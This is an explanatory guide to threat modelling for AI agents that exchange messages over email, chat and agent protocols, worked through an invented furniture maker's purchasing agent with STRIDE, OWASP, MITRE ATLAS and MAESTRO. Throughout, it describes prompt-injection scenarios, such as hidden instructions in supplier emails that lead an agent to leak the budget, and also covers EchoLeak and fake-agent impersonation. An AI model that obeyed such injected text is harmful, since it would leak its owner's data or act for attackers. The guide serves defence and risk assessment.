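# Threat modelling for AI agents that communicate over external channels: threats, mitigations and residual risk in one table

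## What a threat model is and what an external channel adds

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system, usually a diagram of its parts and the data that passes between them, to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Here the system is an AI agent, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Each tool is a piece of ordinary code that does one job, such as sending an email or looking up a record. An agent acts for its owner, the person or organisation that is authorised to give it instructions. It uses an external channel, such as email, chat or a protocol that connects agents, to exchange messages with people or systems that its owner does not control.

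A furniture maker might leave its purchasing to an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, compares their quotes with the company's budget and sends orders. The agent might also send the budget to a supplier, or place an order because an impostor asked for one. A threat model for this agent can fit in one table, with a row for each threat and columns for the initial risk, the mitigation and the residual risk. A colleague can dispute each row, which is hard to do with a general assurance that the agent is secure.

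### The basic terms

A **threat** is a specific way harm could happen. For someone who leaves a bicycle outside a railway station every day, one threat is that a thief rides off with it. A **mitigation** is a measure that prevents a threat, detects it or limits its harm, such as a lock. Even an imperfect lock helps. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says that in software, too, a partial mitigation that slows an attacker down or limits the damage is much better than none.

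Risk combines likelihood and harm. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its guide to risk assessment that likelihood refers to a particular period, such as the next six months or the next year. **Initial risk** is the likelihood and harm of a threat before the mitigation in its row applies. For example, an unlocked bicycle at the station will probably be stolen within the month, and the cyclist will lose the price of a bicycle. **Residual risk** is the likelihood and harm that remain once the mitigation is working. With a lock on, the bicycle might be stolen only once in several years, but the cyclist would lose just as much when it happened. One definition in NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry counts only the risk left after the organisation has documented and performed its response, so a lock that has been bought but not used does not reduce the risk.

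A **trust boundary** is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's examples include the line between the public internet and a private network, and it advises treating data that crosses such a line as possibly untrusted and either checking or blocking it. For the purchasing agent, the obvious boundary is the point where a supplier's email comes in.

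### Four questions and where the table answers them

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions, and the table covers all four.

| Question | Where the answer stands | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | The drawing that goes with the table, and the column that ties each threat to a place in it | It reads suppliers' emails, looks up budgets and sends orders |
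| What can go wrong? | The threat and its initial risk | A supplier learns the highest price the company would pay |
| What are we going to do about it? | The mitigation | Code outside the model blocks any email that contains a figure from the budget file |
| Did we do a good enough job? | The residual risk, with the evidence for it | The agent can still hint, in words, that it could go higher |

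Adam Shostack worked out the four questions between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that they are not specific to technology and apply just as well to crossing a busy street. He lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. So a row whose mitigation column reads "none, accepted" can be complete, provided it gives the reason. His version of the last question is whether we did a good job. His colleagues on the Manifesto changed this to "good enough" with beginners in mind, and he objects mildly that "good enough" is hard to assess. He is right, but a row that states its residual risk at least gives the owner something definite to accept or reject.

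### How a message passes through an agent

Suppose a supplier writes that it can deliver 400 oak boards by Friday and asks for confirmation.

1. **The message arrives.** The channel hands over the text with a label for the sender. In OpenClaw, software for running agents that people reach through services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack, the program then works out which conversation the message belongs to and drops duplicates.
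2. **The text enters the model's context**, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next words. The owner's standing instructions are already there. OpenClaw marks chat history and the details supplied by the channel as untrusted, but the marking is itself only more text in the same context.
3. **The model proposes an action.** Anthropic's *How tool use works* is explicit that the model never runs anything on its own. Its output is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case an email tool, a recipient and a text.
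4. **A tool carries the action out.** Ordinary code takes the request and does the work with the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or access tokens that prove identity or grant access. The result goes back into the context, and the model may then request another tool. This repeats until it stops asking.
5. **A reply leaves** through the channel.

Many useful mitigations apply after the model requests an action and before the tool carries it out. The model can only make the request, so code can refuse it. A **policy check** is a rule that ordinary code enforces between the model and the channel, and that the model cannot override. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation describes places where an owner can attach a policy check, before a tool runs and before a message goes out. In OpenClaw, if one of these checks blocks an action, another check's approval does not unblock it.

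### Why an agent is not a mail program

A mail program also takes in text from strangers, holds a password and sends replies, but it only displays the words "forward me the budget", and nothing happens until a person acts on them. An agent passes the same words to a model whose purpose is to act on written requests. **Prompt injection** is text placed in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, gives the example of an email telling an assistant that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person talks a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. The victim of prompt injection is the agent's owner, and the attacker may have had no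 access to the agent beyond writing to it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the text can never run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A language model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, and it has no separate slot for commands. Training a model to rank its owner's instructions higher, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to work. He thinks these measures may never rule out an attack, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining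 risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text have the same limit. Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure, which probably raises the chance that one succeeds.

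The agent relies on the channel's report to know who sent a message, and either the channel or the software that reads the report can be wrong. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a setting that was supposed to list the senders who may give commands. The software could also accept a conversation's identifier as a sender's, so listing a group chat could let its participants give commands. Even a correct report proves only which account sent the message. In **agent phishing**, a false or unauthorised sender makes a plausible request and the agent fulfils it without verifying who asked. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) separates this from prompt injection because the remedy is to verify the sender rather than to clean up the text.

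Finally, a sent message usually cannot be retracted. A person using a mail program has the same problem but normally sees the draft before sending it, while an agent can go from reading to sending without anyone reviewing the message. In OpenClaw, the model can end its turn by choosing silence, but that does not retract text already delivered. The software also has an option, off by default on nearly all channels, to send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. With this option on, a check that waits for the finished reply would come too late for the first pieces. Preventing a disclosure therefore requires acting before the message is sent, because later measures can only limit the harm.

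### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers had seen a program act on the wrong person's wishes. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

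A **confused deputy** is a program with more authority than the person who misuses it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. The purchasing agent is in the same position. A supplier cannot open the company's order history, but it can email the agent, which has access to it. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, describes a worse case in guidance written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

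Hardy's colleagues first tried a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", where the user hands over a single object that both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so a file name alone gives no access. David C doubts that a repair like this is possible inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". For the system around the model, he recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, a purchasing agent reading a supplier's email could open that supplier's own orders and nothing else. The rule is good, but it prevents the same agent from comparing five quotes against a budget as it reads them, because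 that requires access to all five quotes and the budget. An owner who wants both the protection and the comparison has to split the work so that one component reads the emails and another holds the budget.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an attacker could use prompt injection to steal data. An agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The purchasing agent has all three because it can read the budget, receives suppliers' emails and answers them.

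An agent with a two-way external channel meets two of the conditions by design. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, and reports that the vendors usually fixed them by closing the route by which data got out. A purchasing agent has to write to suppliers, so its owner can narrow that route but cannot close it. That leaves the owner mainly with the choice of what private data the agent can reach, and when.

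The test covers only data theft. An email that persuades the agent to order 4,000 boards instead of 400 harms the company even though no private data leaves it.

### Errors belong in the table too

Much of the security literature starts from an adversary. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes threat modelling as analysis from an adversarial perspective, although its account of agents also covers hallucinations that build on one another. Microsoft's advice on describing a threat begins with the actor who exploits the weakness. A threat model that follows this template strictly has no place for an agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends one of them the other's prices. This error is a **misdirected message**, which can happen without an attacker and reaches a recipient or audience that should not have it.

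NIST's definition of a threat is wide enough to include this. NIST lists the sources of threats as hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters or accidents beyond the organisation's control. It also notes that different causes can produce the same event. For example, a server may go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Shostack chose the question "What can go wrong?" partly to allow more answers and avoid arguments over what counts as a threat.

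Agents also introduce errors. ASD's ACSC lists agents misreading ambiguous instructions, and users or systems submitting requests to the wrong place. Chat services also sometimes deliver a message twice after a lost connection. OpenClaw keeps a record of each message for at most 20 minutes so that it can ignore repeats. A later repeat could start a second run, which might cause a purchasing agent to place a second order.

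The same mitigation often works against both errors and attacks. A policy check that lets a quote go only to the address on file for that supplier stops both a confused agent and a manipulated one from sending it elsewhere. But the two risks need separate estimates. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of an error on past records and other data. Attackers also change their methods in response to a defence, which NIST calls threat shifting. If the agent picked the wrong supplier in 3 of its last 1,000 emails, that rate is a fair forecast for the next 1,000, as long as the agent and its work stay the same. The same rate of success for malicious emails would be a less reliable forecast, because the next attacker may copy the three that got through.

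## Drawing the system and listing the threats

The furniture maker and its purchasing agent are invented for illustration. The firm has twelve employees. Its agent reads and answers suppliers' emails in a shared mailbox, posts summaries and approval requests to the firm's team chat, and exchanges orders directly with the agent of one large timber supplier. The firm rents its language model from a provider, so the model runs on another company's computers. Email and chat reach the agent through a message gateway, a program that signs in to both services and passes messages in each direction.

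### The drawing

*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues) describes the data flow diagram that Microsoft's engineers use for this work. It has symbols for processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (arrows) and interactors (people and outside systems at the edges). Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. A whiteboard sketch of the purchasing agent is enough, and it should contain at least the following.

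| Data flow | Assets it carries | Identities and credentials | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email, through the gateway, to the agent | Quotes, invoices, delivery dates | The supplier's address; the gateway's access token for the mailbox | Public internet to the firm |
| Agent's reply, through the gateway, to the supplier | Orders, acceptances, questions | The firm's purchasing address; the same token | The firm to the public internet |
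| Agent to team chat and back | Price comparisons, approvals, instructions from staff | Staff accounts; the agent's chat account and its token | The firm to the chat company, and staff to agent |
| Agent to the timber supplier's agent and back | Orders and confirmations | One identity and one key for each agent | One company to another |
| Agent to the model provider and back | Everything the model reads, and the actions it proposes | The firm's account and key with the provider | The firm to the provider |
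| Agent to the firm's own files and back | Budget, order history, notes on suppliers, logs | The agent's account on the file server | The model's requests to the firm's records |

The flow to the model provider is easy to leave out because nobody at the firm thinks of it as a message, but it carries every email and budget figure the model needs. The gateway should have its own box because it holds the credentials for both email and chat, so whoever controls it can read and write as the agent.

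Configuration files belong in the drawing too. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file.

Hernan and colleagues give some signs of a bad drawing, such as a data store that nobody reads, which means a reader is missing. At the furniture maker, the missing reader is the bookkeeper, who checks invoices against the order history before paying them and would therefore be the one to pay a false invoice. They also recommend drawing anything beyond a trust boundary as a plain box, because an attacker doesn't have to use the software the firm expects. The timber supplier's agent is therefore one box, even if the supplier has explained in detail how it works.

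The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a step-by-step guide for agent systems, describes what to record for each arrow that crosses a dotted line. The modeller notes whether anything there verifies the caller's identity and permissions, checks the input, encrypts the data, limits the rate and keeps a log. The modeller also notes where the system trusts something without checking it. The purchasing agent so far trusts the sender's name on an email, so the modeller lists that before applying any formal method.

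### STRIDE on two flows

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines spoofing as pretending to be someone or something else, tampering as changing data without authorisation, and repudiation as not claiming responsibility for an action. It defines information disclosure as seeing data without permission, denial of service as overwhelming the system, and elevation of privilege as having permissions one should not have. Each kind of threat would break a corresponding property that the system should have.

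| Threat | Property at stake | Inbound supplier email | Outbound reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes from an address that resembles the timber supplier's | Someone with the mailbox password sends an order as the firm |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone with access to the email on its way changes the bank details on an invoice | An order for 400 boards arrives as an order for 4,000 |
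| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A supplier denies having quoted £18 a board | The firm cannot tell whether the agent or an employee sent an order from the shared mailbox |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor reads a quote on its way in | The reply contains a figure from the budget |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of junk emails use up the firm's allowance with the model provider, and real quotes wait | The mail provider suspends the account for sending too much |
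| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text in a quote gets the agent to open records that the supplier may not see | A supplier talks the agent into confirming an order larger than it may approve alone |

Hernan and colleagues apply only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to a data flow. They apply spoofing and repudiation to the interactors at its ends, and all six threats to a process such as the agent. The table above instead groups each flow with both its ends, which is quicker for a small system and loses little.

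Prompt injection appears here under elevation of privilege because it lets a stranger use the agent's permissions. Someone else might call it tampering with the agent's context, or spoofing the owner. Hernan and colleagues give an example with the same ambiguity, in which deleting a name from a list of salespeople could count as tampering or as denial of service. They advise against worrying about the terminology, and the choice of category matters little here because the categories are meant to help find threats.

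Repudiation, the least familiar of the six threats, is the denial of an action. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a teaching sheet from a US engineering college, reproduces Shostack's definition, in which a denial can be honest or false and the designer asks what evidence exists. For example, a supplier may sincerely remember quoting £21 a board when its email offered £18. Without the original email, the firm cannot establish which price was offered.

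### Four questions about mistakes

Information disclosure can happen by accident, but a team that has spent an hour imagining attackers will probably overlook this. A separate round of questions about each outgoing message corrects the oversight.

- Could it go to the wrong recipient? A supplier copies a haulage company into an email, and the agent replies to everyone with the agreed price.
- Could it have the wrong content? The agent writes to the right supplier but attaches the sheet that compares all five quotes.
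- Could it go at the wrong time? The agent accepts a quote that expired yesterday, or sends an order before the manager has approved it.
- Could it go more than once? The mail server accepts an order, the connection drops before the gateway receives the acknowledgement, and the agent sends the order again. The firm now has 800 boards on the way.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners underrate errors. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free software security guidance, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. Its 2026 ranking gave 75% of the weight to a vote of practitioners and 25% to data from 6,639 real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), voters ranked misinformation (false or misleading output) near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data and rose two places overall. Incident databases are skewed because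 they usually omit attacks that defences stop, which is how OWASP explains the small number of recorded prompt injections. Still, the gap between the vote and the incident data is wide enough to justify a separate round of questions about errors.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also treats errors as a source of threats. Seven of its 17 families of threats to agents come from flaws in the agent itself, such as losing track of context, making bad decisions or carrying out actions incorrectly.

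### Checking the list against published ones

A team can list only the threats its members know and remember. Published lists help, but they work better as a check afterwards than as a starting point, because each has gaps.

The December 2025 version of OWASP's guide lists 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17. Six questions determine which threats apply to a given agent: whether it plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people's involvement to do its work, and works with other agents. The answers are all yes for the purchasing agent, so all 17 threats apply. Four of them bear most directly on messages between parties.

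- T9, identity spoofing and impersonation, covers an attacker who poses as a user or an agent, or who steals the agent's own lasting identity. In one of OWASP's scenarios the attacker finds a long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to act as the agent across the company's services. The attacker never converses with the agent, so the agent's guardrails do not help, and the access lasts until someone revokes or replaces the token.
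- T12, agent communication poisoning, covers false information in the messages that agents exchange, including messages that an attacker intercepts, alters or delays.
- T13, rogue agents, covers a malicious or compromised agent among those that work together. OWASP describes one that hides malicious logic in its output, which other agents then take in and pass on.
- T16, insecure inter-agent protocol abuse, covers flaws in the protocols themselves. OWASP's examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. A malicious agent might exploit a missing check so that a sensitive action goes ahead although no user agreed to it.

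The purchasing agent's link to the timber supplier shows how the last three threats differ. If someone changes the quantity in an order in transit, that is T12. If an attacker controls the supplier's agent, that is T13. If the protocol lets an order count as confirmed without the confirmation step, that is T16.

None of the 17 threats on OWASP's list covers an email sent to the wrong supplier by mistake. OWASP includes only threats that agents introduce or change, and refers readers to other lists for the rest. A firm that filled in its table by working through this list would probably have no row for such an ordinary failure.

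OWASP (2025) announced the **Top 10 for Agentic Applications**, a shorter list numbered ASI01 to ASI10, on 9 December 2025. It is the right top ten for an agent. The leads of OWASP's older list for language-model applications say that it covers the model as one component, and that the risk moves to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects.

ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives an example in *Agentic Security* (2026) of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's descriptor, the record other agents use to identify it. The other agents accept the fake and send it messages, and the attacker reads or changes the instructions in them. The purchasing agent would be exposed to this if it looked up the timber supplier's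 agent in a public directory instead of using an address and key the two firms had agreed on.

The Top 10 has no separate entry for missing records or overload, which are T8 and T4 in the longer list. A firm with time for only one of OWASP's lists should use the longer one.

**MITRE ATLAS.** ATLAS is MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). Its entries describe how an attack works more exactly than OWASP's do. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker who gets sensitive data into the inputs of a tool that can write, such as one that sends email, so that the theft looks like a normal action. In a variant that a small firm could easily miss, a malicious tool can change the destination of a different, legitimate tool while the owner is using it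 normally. If the furniture maker installs a free tool for calculating freight costs, that tool could redirect the agent's emails.

ATLAS also records how mature each technique is. When MITRE applied ATLAS to OpenClaw in February 2026, it marked each technique as either demonstrated or realised in practice, and used maturity as a rough proxy for likelihood. It marked exfiltration through an agent's tools as already realised. For three techniques, including one that switches off the agent's own security settings, MITRE listed the mitigation only as "Still Under Investigation", which is more useful than a weak mitigation added to fill the space.

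MITRE ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. OWASP is also revising its guidance and published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* in November 2026. A team should therefore record which version of a list it checked and when. ATLAS covers only adversaries, so it does not include misdirected messages.

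**MAESTRO.** This is a method rather than a list. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent system into seven layers, has the modeller look for threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. For the purchasing agent the layers would be:

1. the rented model;
2. the data it works with, such as the budget and the notes on suppliers;
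3. the software framework that runs the agent;
4. the server and the gateway;
5. monitoring and logs;
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others;
7. the outside world of suppliers and their agents.

The layers help reveal threats that a drawing of messages leaves out. Someone who has traced emails in and out may never have considered the logs, where Huang lists accidental exposure of sensitive data as a threat. But Huang's list is long, with about 50 threats across the layers, and a furniture maker can do little about some of them, such as theft of the model or manipulation of agent marketplaces. OWASP considers MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but does not follow it or any other single method, partly because methods can put newcomers off. A firm of twelve would probably get the most from MAESTRO by spending ten minutes on the names of its seven layers.

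The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* uses an earlier version of OWASP's list that ends at T15, so it omits T16, on the protocols between agents, and T17, on compromised software suppliers.

### Attacks that take several steps

Some critics think STRIDE is the wrong tool for agents. Huang objects that it has no categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and does not cover how agents affect one another. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) makes the more serious objection that people apply STRIDE to one component at a time, while an attack on an agent may leave every component looking sound.

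Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email, with no click from the victim. Such an attack can succeed without breaking the mailbox's login, the search function's filters, the restrictions on who can reach the model's settings, or any tool's permission checks, so a review of each part could miss it. A stranger's text enters by email, the assistant later retrieves it during another task, the text changes the assistant's goal, and a permitted tool sends the data out.

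Hernan and colleagues conceded much of this from the start. They could not show that components which each resist spoofing still resist it when combined, and they wrote that threats often appear only when systems are combined. They supplemented STRIDE with threat trees, ready-made diagrams that break a general threat down into specific attacks. In their example, salespeople send in their sales figures and whoever sells the most wins a trip to Hawaii. A question in the tree about replayed messages exposed an attack that the analysis had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same valid figures twice.

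Schneider would also keep STRIDE, but add scenarios that follow one piece of hostile input through the system and record at each step what could go wrong and what would stop it. In a scenario for the purchasing agent, a stranger might email a quote that contains a hidden instruction. The agent saves a summary of the quote, including the instruction, in its notes on suppliers. A week later, an employee asks in the team chat for a price comparison, and the agent reads its notes. The instruction leads it to open the budget and email the stranger a "clarification" that includes the firm's top price. The agent is allowed to take each of these actions.

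For the worst scenarios, Schneider draws an attack tree. It has the bad outcome at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, and it shows which steps are alternatives and which must all succeed together. This one starts from a harm and includes an accident, so it is slightly broader than an attack tree in the strict sense:

- An outsider learns the firm's budget, by any one of these routes:
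  - the agent follows hidden instructions, which requires all of these:
    - the outsider's text reaches the model;
    - the agent can open the budget while that text is in its context;
    - a message containing the figure can reach the outsider;
  - the outsider poses as the manager and asks for it;
  - the outsider signs in with a stolen credential and reads it;
  - the agent sends it to the outsider by mistake.

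The conditions under the first route are Willison's lethal trifecta, and removing any one of them closes that route. The routes are alternatives, so the firm has to consider each. The tree also shows where one measure works against more than one route. Code that stops budget figures from leaving by email would close the routes through hidden instructions and through a mistake. It would also help against the false manager if he asked by email, but not against the stolen credential.

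Schneider is right about the usual practice, but the flaw can be fixed. In the table above, asking about elevation of privilege turned up a quote that gets the agent to open the wrong records, but it did not reveal the week's delay, the role of the notes, or the several places where the firm could interrupt the attack. Attack trees take time, and a small firm needs them only for the two or three outcomes that would hurt it most.

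### What counts as one row

By now the furniture maker has a long list of threats. Some entries are techniques, some are consequences, and several repeat each other. Duplicates do no harm while people are still collecting threats, but they must be removed before anyone rates the risks.

Each row should describe one cause, one path and one harm, such as "A stranger poses as the timber supplier, writes to the shared mailbox and receives the firm's payment." "Phishing" is too broad for a row, because nobody can estimate its likelihood or cost without first deciding what happens.

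By the same test, prompt injection, the best-known threat to agents, does not get its own row, because it is a technique that can lead to many different harms. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OWASP maps it to six of the ten categories in its agentic Top 10. In OWASP's worked example of an office assistant, eight of the eleven threats have an example that starts with an injection. These injections make the assistant leak data through a calendar invitation, corrupt customer records, or replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's. A single row for all of these would need one likelihood and one level of harm, and any figure would be wrong for most of them.

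Threats that need different mitigations should have separate rows. OWASP's T9 includes a false sender, a thief with the agent's access token, and an email that tricks the agent into writing to people in its user's name. Verifying senders addresses only the first of these, and revoking the token addresses only the second. Neither stops the third, because the agent itself writes the messages, so T9 needs three rows. A reply that goes to everyone on a thread and a reply that goes to a supplier with a similar name can share a row, because the same check on recipients would catch both.

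An error and an attack should stay in separate rows even when one mitigation covers both, because their likelihoods need separate estimates.

One threat can also lead to others. Someone who steals the mailbox password can read quotes, pose as the firm and delete the evidence. Hernan and colleagues warn against tracing every consequence. The table stays readable if each row stops at the harm its own mitigation is meant to prevent and refers to other rows by number.

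### The seven rows

Applied to the purchasing agent, these rules leave seven rows. The last column gives the closest entries in STRIDE and in OWASP's two lists.

| Row | Cause | Path | Harm | Closest published entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Misdirected message | The agent or its software picks the wrong recipient, or includes something the recipient should not have | Outbound email or team chat | A supplier learns the budget or a competitor's price | Information disclosure; none in T1 to T17 |
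| R2 Impersonated sender | Someone poses as a supplier, a manager or another agent, and the agent does not verify who is asking | Inbound email, chat or agent link | The firm pays or informs an impostor | Spoofing; T9; ASI03, ASI07 |
| R3 Leaked credential | A password, key or token ends up in a message, a log or an exposed file | The attacker signs in directly, without going through the agent | The attacker reads the firm's mail and sends orders in its name | Spoofing; T9; ASI03 |
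| R4 Compromised agent | An attacker steers the agent through its inputs, memory, tools, software or account | The agent's own permitted actions | The agent discloses data or places orders for the attacker | Elevation of privilege; T1, T2, T6, T13, T17; ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI06, ASI10 |
| R5 Interception | Someone between the firm and the other party reads, alters, replays or replaces messages | Email in transit, the gateway, the link to the supplier's agent | The firm pays into the wrong account or receives the wrong order | Tampering, information disclosure; T12, T16; ASI07 |
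| R6 Message loop or flood | Two automatic systems keep answering each other, software resends a message, or someone sends thousands | Any channel, in either direction | Duplicate orders, a large bill from the model provider, real quotes left waiting | Denial of service; T4 |
| R7 Missing records | The firm keeps no adequate log, or someone alters or deletes it | Every flow | The firm cannot prove what it ordered or find out what went wrong | Repudiation; T8 |

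Under the rule about splitting, R4 ought to be two rows, because checking where a piece of software came from does not protect against a hostile email. The two threats share a row here because limits on what the agent may do reduce the harm from both. A firm that installs many third-party tools should divide the row into R4a for hostile inputs and R4b for hostile software. R6 combines a fault with an attack, which goes against the exception above, and a firm that expects deliberate flooding should split that row as well.

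The table has no row for two of the mistakes from the earlier questions: ordering the wrong quantity from the right supplier, and ordering too early or too late. An employee ordering by telephone could make either mistake just as easily, so they are risks of purchasing more than of the channel. The firm can add them as R8 and R9 if it doesn't track them elsewhere.

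## Designing the table and rating residual risk

The furniture maker has now listed seven threats, each with a cause, a path and a harm. It doesn't yet know which threats are worth spending money on, or how well its defences work. To find out, it needs more columns in the table and a way to rate risk that a colleague can check.

### Ten columns

| Column | What goes in it | What goes wrong without it |
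|---|---|---|
| ID | A short label that never changes, such as R1 | People lose track of which threat a test or an email is about |
| Threat | One cause, one path and one harm | Each reader imagines a different event, so no two estimates agree |
| Flow and boundary | The arrow in the drawing and the trust boundary it crosses | The firm guards its email and forgets that the same prices go out through chat |
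| Initial risk | Likelihood over a stated period, and harm, before the row's mitigation | Nobody can tell what the mitigation achieves |
| Mitigation | The measure, described closely enough for someone to build it or find it | "Access control" could mean a password or a locked door |
| How it works | Prevents, detects or limits | The firm treats an alert as if it had stopped the message |
| What remains | The ways the harm can still happen, in words | The residual rating is a bare opinion |
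| Residual risk | Likelihood and harm with the mitigation working, in the same units as the initial risk | Readers assume that a threat with a mitigation is a solved problem |
| Row owner | One named person | Everyone assumes that someone else is checking |
| Test | A trial that could show the mitigation failing, with its date and result | The firm relies on a check that someone switched off in March |

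Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates* include blank forms for a threat register and for residual risk.

The "how it works" column shortens the four types of control in the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*: preventive, detective, corrective (which help the firm recover) and deterrent (which discourage attackers). The guide calls for at least one preventive and one detective control against every threat of high or critical severity. This is a good rule for messages because when a preventive check breaks, it usually does so silently, and without a detective control the firm would learn of the failure from a supplier.

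The firm owns the agent, but each row of the table needs its own owner. In GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, engineers turn threats into follow-up tasks, each with a directly responsible individual and a due date. For R1, the furniture maker should name its purchasing manager, who would have to deal with a supplier that had seen a rival's price. The contractor who installed the agent knows more about the software but loses nothing when it fails.

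A planned mitigation must not lower the residual risk. The NIST definition quoted earlier counts only a response that the organisation has performed, and the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* is stricter. It treats every mitigation as planned if the modeller cannot inspect the code, unless the vendor's attestation or an independent audit provides evidence that the mitigation exists. Until the furniture maker's check is running, the residual risk of R1 equals its initial risk. The firm can write the figure it hopes for beside the current one, with a date.

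Compare two attempts at the same row.

| Column | Useless row | Usable row |
|---|---|---|
| ID | | R1 |
| Threat | Data leak | The agent sends a message to the wrong supplier, or includes something the recipient should not have, and a supplier learns the budget or a competitor's price |
| Flow and boundary | | Agent's reply, through the gateway, to the supplier; the firm to the public internet |
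| Initial risk | | 5 a year, about $4,000 each |
| Mitigation | Use encryption | A policy check blocks any email about an order unless it goes to the address on file for that supplier |
| How it works | | Prevents |
| What remains | | The address on file is wrong; the right supplier gets the wrong attachment |
| Residual risk | Low | 1 a year, about $4,000 |
| Row owner | | Purchasing manager |
| Test | | Every quarter, 100 drafts with a planted error, sent to a dummy mailbox |

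Encryption hides a message from people between the sender and the recipient, but it doesn't protect a message sent to the wrong supplier, who can decrypt it like any other recipient. So the useless row lists a measure that has no effect on the most likely kind of leak, then rates the residual risk as low. The row is so vague that nobody can point to the part that is wrong.

### How published tables handle residual risk

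Several organisations have published tables of threats to agents, and none of them has all ten columns.

OWASP gives each of its 17 threats an ID, a name, a description and a list of mitigations. Against T12, false information in messages between agents, it recommends cryptographic authentication, monitoring, and agreement among several agents before a critical decision. It does not estimate the remaining risk, which depends on who uses the agent and for what. Some of the mitigations also have gaps. For T13, rogue agents, OWASP acknowledges that no cryptographic method yet exists for attesting to a language model's integrity, and recommends controlled hosting, regular attack exercises and monitoring instead. A firm that copies OWASP's table gets a good list of mitigations but has to do nearly all of the residual risk assessment itself.

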